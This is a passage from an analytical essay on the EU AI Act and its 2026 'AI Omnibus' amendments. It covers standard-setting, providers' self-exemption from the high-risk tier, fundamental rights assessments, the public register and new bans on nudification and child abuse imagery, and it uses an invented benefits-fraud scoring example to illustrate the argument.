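In 2025, Yeung and the consultant Patricia Shaw proposed a remedy, which the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises. Standards bodies would keep writing standards meant mainly to help products work together or to set minimum levels of health and safety. Where a provider's interests conflict with those of other people, or the safeguards are politically controversial, the Commission would oversee the drafting of "common specifications" in a more open process. The AI Act already allows the Commission to issue these if suitable standards are missing, and a provider that follows them gets the same presumption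 of compliance. CEN and CENELEC were about to miss their August 2025 deadline, which Yeung saw as an opportunity for the Commission to step in.

This would make the people who write the rules more accountable, but they would still have to turn rights into requirements that a company can follow. Companies would also lobby the Commission, as they did when it organised the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Kaminski and Selbst report that more than a thousand participants contributed, but that the model companies lobbied intensely and got privileged access to the latest text. Kaminski and Selbst judge that the Commission withstood the pressure.

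### An invented example: scoring benefit claimants

Suppose a benefits office uses software to score 100,000 claimants for fraud and suspends payments to everyone the software flags. The provider then improves the software. The figures below are invented.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Real fraud cases flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
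| Share of flags that are correct | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong flags among 10,000 claimants born abroad | 1,000 (10%) | 700 (7%) |
| Wrong flags among the other 90,000 claimants | 3,000 (3.3%) | 300 (0.3%) |

The simplest way to apply the Act's definition of risk is to multiply probability by severity. If every wrongful suspension does one unit of harm, the expected harm falls by 75 per cent, from 4,000 units to 1,000. The provider could record the fix as a success and judge the residual risk acceptable. But the formula does not determine whether the acceptable number of wrongful suspensions is 100, 1,000 or 4,000, so somebody has to choose the limit.

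A court applying the Charter test would still ask whether any law allows the office to score people this way, and whether the suspensions leave the essence of their rights intact. It would ask whether the office could catch as much fraud less intrusively, such as by requesting documents before stopping a payment. It would also have to decide whether the money saved justifies leaving 1,000 honest households without income.

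The overall figures also don't show how error rates differ between groups. Since the fix, the share of claimants born abroad whom the software wrongly flags has fallen from 10 to 7 per cent, but it now wrongly flags them at 21 times the rate of other claimants, up from 3 times. A careful risk manager would also calculate the figures for each group, but would need a legal standard to decide whether the difference was discriminatory.

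The Charter test allows some errors, and the fix would help the office in court. Half of the flags are now correct, up from a fifth, and the office catches as much fraud while harming fewer honest people. A court could find the old version disproportionate and the new one lawful, especially if an official reviewed each flag before stopping a payment. Claimants who want to challenge the system need the error rates as much as the provider does.

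### Better risk analysis or a legal threshold

Ebers thinks the trouble with the Act is that it is not risk-based enough. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, says in *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024) that it commissioned this work, which it calls an independent study.

Ebers argues that regulating by risk helps authorities set priorities and direct scarce resources to the most dangerous systems. But he finds that legislators settled the tiers by political compromise, with little evidence, and did not properly weigh the benefits of AI against its risks. As a result, the high-risk list can cover a tool that only finds duplicates in a dataset, unless its provider documents why it should be exempt. Some risky health software is left off the list because it does not count as a medical device. Ebers wants the Commission to correct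 this by issuing guidelines and using evidence to revise the list.

He agrees with much of the criticism concerning fundamental rights. He thinks risk regulation is ill-suited to protecting these rights because conduct is either lawful or unlawful, and because even immense harm to individuals can be dismissed in an analysis of society as a whole. This contrast between risk and rights is a little too sharp, as Gellert's comparison of the two approaches suggests, because proportionality is a matter of degree.

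Weighing benefits, as Ebers proposes, would bring risk analysis closer to the Charter test, since a court also considers what a measure achieves. In the welfare benefits example, the analysis would then include the value of the fraud detected, which would also give the provider another reason to call 1,000 wrongful suspensions acceptable.

The legal scholar Pavlidis treats rights as legal thresholds, so rights analysis and risk analysis could serve different purposes. The benefits office would first have to establish that it may score claimants at all. It could then assess the remaining risk to help decide how strict the safeguards should be. The data protection authorities had made a similar division in 2014. Article 9 has no separate threshold step. It requires the provider to judge a level of risk, so whether the office may lawfully score claimants is likely to be settled under other laws,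 and only if somebody brings a case.

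## 2025 to 2026: The Act is amended before its high-risk rules apply

The duties in Article 9 apply only to providers of high-risk systems. Under Article 6(3), a provider can sometimes decide for itself that its system is not high-risk, even when the system's use is on the Act's high-risk list. In November 2025, before the high-risk rules had started to apply, the Commission proposed a set of amendments to the Act, including one that would remove these decisions from the public register.

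### How a provider leaves the high-risk list

Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so software that handles job applications counts as high-risk unless the company selling it can show that it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence any decision. To qualify for this exception, the software must meet at least one of four conditions, which Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, or do preparatory work for an assessment. It may also detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as long as it does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.

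The law firm Freshfields cites turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, so a tool that copies details from CVs into a spreadsheet would probably qualify. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* notes that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling includes using personal data to predict how well somebody will do a job, so software that ranks the applicants would not qualify.

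If the company decides the exemption applies, it must record its reasons before putting the software on the market, and it must register it in an EU database. A national authority may ask to see the assessment, but no authority has to approve it. The company then avoids nearly all the requirements for high-risk systems.

This spares harmless tools, such as the duplicate finder that Ebers mentioned. But preparatory work can also decide a case. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish the person's country of origin. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a provider might call this a preparatory task, although an uncorrected mistake could lead to someone being wrongly refused asylum. A regulator could answer that the software profiles the applicant and so cannot be exempt.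 But the regulator would first have to learn of the provider's decision, and the public cannot see the part of the register that covers migration and policing.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, and it published a draft on 19 May. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make providers responsible for classifying their systems, under the supervision of national authorities. Under the draft, a provider whose marketing promotes high-risk uses cannot avoid the high-risk class merely by excluding those uses in its terms of service. Freshfields reads the draft as allowing a component of a larger system to stay outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can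 interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### How organisations assess rights in practice

FRA's study gives some idea of how well companies and public bodies would use this discretion. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers held 38 interviews with experts and with people who develop or use systems likely to count as high-risk. They looked at asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They also spoke to 18 members of the public in focus groups and interviews.

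None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly checked data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Nobody working in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Many relied on human oversight to catch mistakes, although people tend to trust a computer's output too readily. Some interviewees thought Article 6(3) exempted their systems, and people discussing the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

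The sample is small, and the interviews took place soon after legislators adopted the Act, when many interviewees were still waiting for guidance, so the study can't show that the Act's assessments will fail. Several interviewees expected the Act to help them build better systems, and FRA found more awareness of discrimination than in its 2020 research. But the results support Smuha and Yeung's doubts about leaving providers to judge risks to rights on their own. FRA concluded that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight, and asked the Commission to delete any of the four conditions that providers interpret too broadly. The Act already gives the Commission that power, provided it has concrete and reliable evidence that deletion is necessary.

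### Why the Commission reopened the Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, became known as the AI Omnibus. The Commission presented it as a simplification measure, alongside a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

The main practical reason for the amendment was the lack of harmonised standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities to enforce the Act. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the burden could be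 eased without lowering the protection of rights.

Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the amendments, put more weight on competitiveness. In a Parliament press release reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, she said Europe needed to support start-ups and "make it easier to build AI in Europe". Her co-rapporteur, Michael McNamara, stressed the new ban on apps that make fake nude images.

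Missing standards are a good reason for some delay, because a provider that prepares without them may have to redo the work when they arrive. But their absence does not explain why the Commission also wanted to shorten the public register or relax the staff training requirement. EDRi and eight other organisations argued in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission should have dealt with the delays through timely guidance and properly funded authorities.

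They also objected to how the Commission had prepared the proposal. In 2021 it had published an impact assessment, but this time it published only a staff working document. In an open letter signed in April 2026, EDRi and dozens of other groups accused the Commission of breaking its own rules on lawmaking. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on civic freedoms, complained in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission had invited mainly companies to its "reality check" meetings. The Commission had also not consulted the Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts and interest groups that the Act provides for, because the forum still did not exist by May 2026.

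Legislators changed the proposal, so the Commission's consultations did not settle the outcome. Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a deal expected in late April was delayed because negotiators disagreed about products that already have their own safety laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that negotiators reached agreement on 7 May and that Parliament approved the text on 16 June. The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for listed high-risk systems would have begun to apply.

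### What the AI Omnibus changed

| Subject | Act as adopted in 2024 | After the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk systems | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | Rules apply from 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery | High-risk rules apply directly | Machinery law applies instead, and the Commission must add AI requirements to it |
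| Staff knowledge of AI | Organisations must do their best to ensure a sufficient level | Organisations must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Sensitive personal data used to detect bias | Providers of high-risk systems may use it if strictly necessary | Providers and deployers of any AI system may use it if strictly necessary |
| Simplified technical documentation | Small and medium-sized companies | Also companies with up to about 750 employees, within financial limits |
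| Access to documents for equality and human rights bodies | Direct requests under the Act | Requests through the market surveillance authority |

The rules for listed systems therefore start 16 months later than planned, although EDRi's paper and ECNL both say 15. The requirement for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) is in the same part of the Act and is also delayed until December 2027.

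Some providers gain much more than 16 months. The Act already exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules began to apply, unless their design later changed significantly, and this cut-off has now moved with the start date. The European Parliament and Council also clarified that the exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 may keep selling that model to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. ECNL expects providers of non-compliant systems to rush them to market before the deadline.

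Developers usually keep updating their software, so the number of systems that remain exempt in the long run will depend on which updates count as significant. The exemption also covers deployers, so a bank that keeps using an old credit-scoring system would not need to carry out a FRIA. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without a significant update. People rejected by an old hiring system may therefore never get the protection that the Act will eventually give benefits claimants.

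#### The register

The Commission had wanted to abolish registration for providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption. Registration is the only public trace of a company's decision to exempt itself. Without it, providers would still have recorded their reasons internally, but authorities would often not have known which providers to ask. In February 2026, 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals wrote to legislators to oppose the change. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) cites the Commission's own estimate that a company would save only about €100 by not registering.

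Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register but removed two items from the entry. A provider no longer has to list the countries where it offers the system or summarise why it considers the system exempt. It must still describe the system's purpose and name the condition it relies on. A journalist could learn from the entry that a company believes its recruitment tool performs a "narrow procedural task", but not why the company believes this or whether employers in her country can buy the tool. She would need the company or an authority to explain the reasoning.

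#### Rights assessments and data protection assessments

Legislators also kept FRIAs, which some companies had wanted them to abolish. Under the amended Article 27, a deployer may refer to its data protection impact assessment (DPIA), or copy parts of it, wherever the DPIA already meets one of the article's requirements. For example, a hospital that has already described which patients a system will affect does not need to write the description again. ECNL had recommended this approach in its guide to FRIAs.

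EDRi and its partners accept cross-references in principle but fear that deployers will claim that a DPIA covers everything. FRA's interviews provide some grounds for this fear. The text does not let a DPIA fully replace a FRIA, because a deployer may refer to the DPIA but must still carry out the FRIA. The Commission's AI Office is preparing a standard questionnaire, and much will depend on whether it includes questions about rights that a DPIA usually misses.

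ECNL regards the proposed changes to the GDPR as a bigger threat than the AI Omnibus. The Commission has proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which would depend more on whether the organisation holding the data can identify the person. A provider might then argue that its system uses no personal data and so does not profile anyone, which would remove the main barrier to an Article 6(3) exemption. The narrower definition could also weaken the argument that the AI Act can leave gaps because the GDPR fills them. The institutions were still negotiating the proposal in May 2026.

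### The new bans

The AI Omnibus also tightened the Act. At Parliament's initiative, legislators added two bans that the Commission had not proposed, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigations.

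A company may not sell a system designed to make such material. It also may not sell one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes, unless the company has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. The Act does not count people who use AI for private, non-professional purposes as deployers, so other laws, including criminal law, would have to cover someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home.

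Whether the ban applies to a general image generator therefore depends on how well its safeguards work. The regulation treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abuse. That requires a judgment about residual risk, even though the practice is banned. In the regulation, legislators also applied the Charter test to the freedoms that the ban restricts, and concluded that the ban is proportionate and respects the essence of freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

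EDRi and its partners called the harms real and severe but criticised the ban on intimate images. They feared that companies would also block lawful material, such as sexual health information and consensual adult content. They thought legislators should have used the Act's annual review of banned practices, which would have left time to consult the people affected. They also pointed out that the Act still allows police and migration authorities to use emotion recognition, and EU companies to export systems they cannot sell at home.

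The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, though one day is too short to judge enforcement. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices do not cover the new bans, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out.

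### Campaigners defend the tiers

In November 2021, EDRi and Access Now helped draft the statement that called the risk-based approach "dysfunctional". In June 2026 the same two groups, with AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and others, asked Parliament to reject the AI Omnibus, partly because it would weaken the Act's high-risk tier. They wanted the high-risk rules to start on time and apply across all sectors. They wrote that exemptions "must remain proportionate to the actual risks of the AI system", and they objected to easier rules for mid-sized companies because a company with a few hundred employees can build surveillance tools as harmful as a large company's.

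The campaigners' defence of the high-risk rules is less of a reversal than it seems. Most of the 2021 demands already worked within the Commission's tiers, and the 2026 paper still says that the Act doesn't protect rights properly. The campaigners also had good reason to defend the high-risk rules, which were most of what they had won. But the argument about company size does involve a concession by Access Now, which objected in 2021 to using risk to decide which systems to assess and has now signed a paper that uses risk to decide which companies deserve an exemption.

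Legislators also appealed to risk when they narrowed the definition of a safety component in a product, because the old one might make more systems high-risk than "the risk-based approach" justified. EDRi and its partners replied that AI in factory machinery can also monitor workers or set their pace, which machinery law was not written to control. That objection is only partly right, because systems that monitor workers' performance, or allocate tasks according to their behaviour, are on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which the move to machinery law leaves unchanged. The risk to workers' rights is greater where a provider describes such a system as a tool for efficiency or quality control and nobody checks whether it also evaluates the people who work with it.
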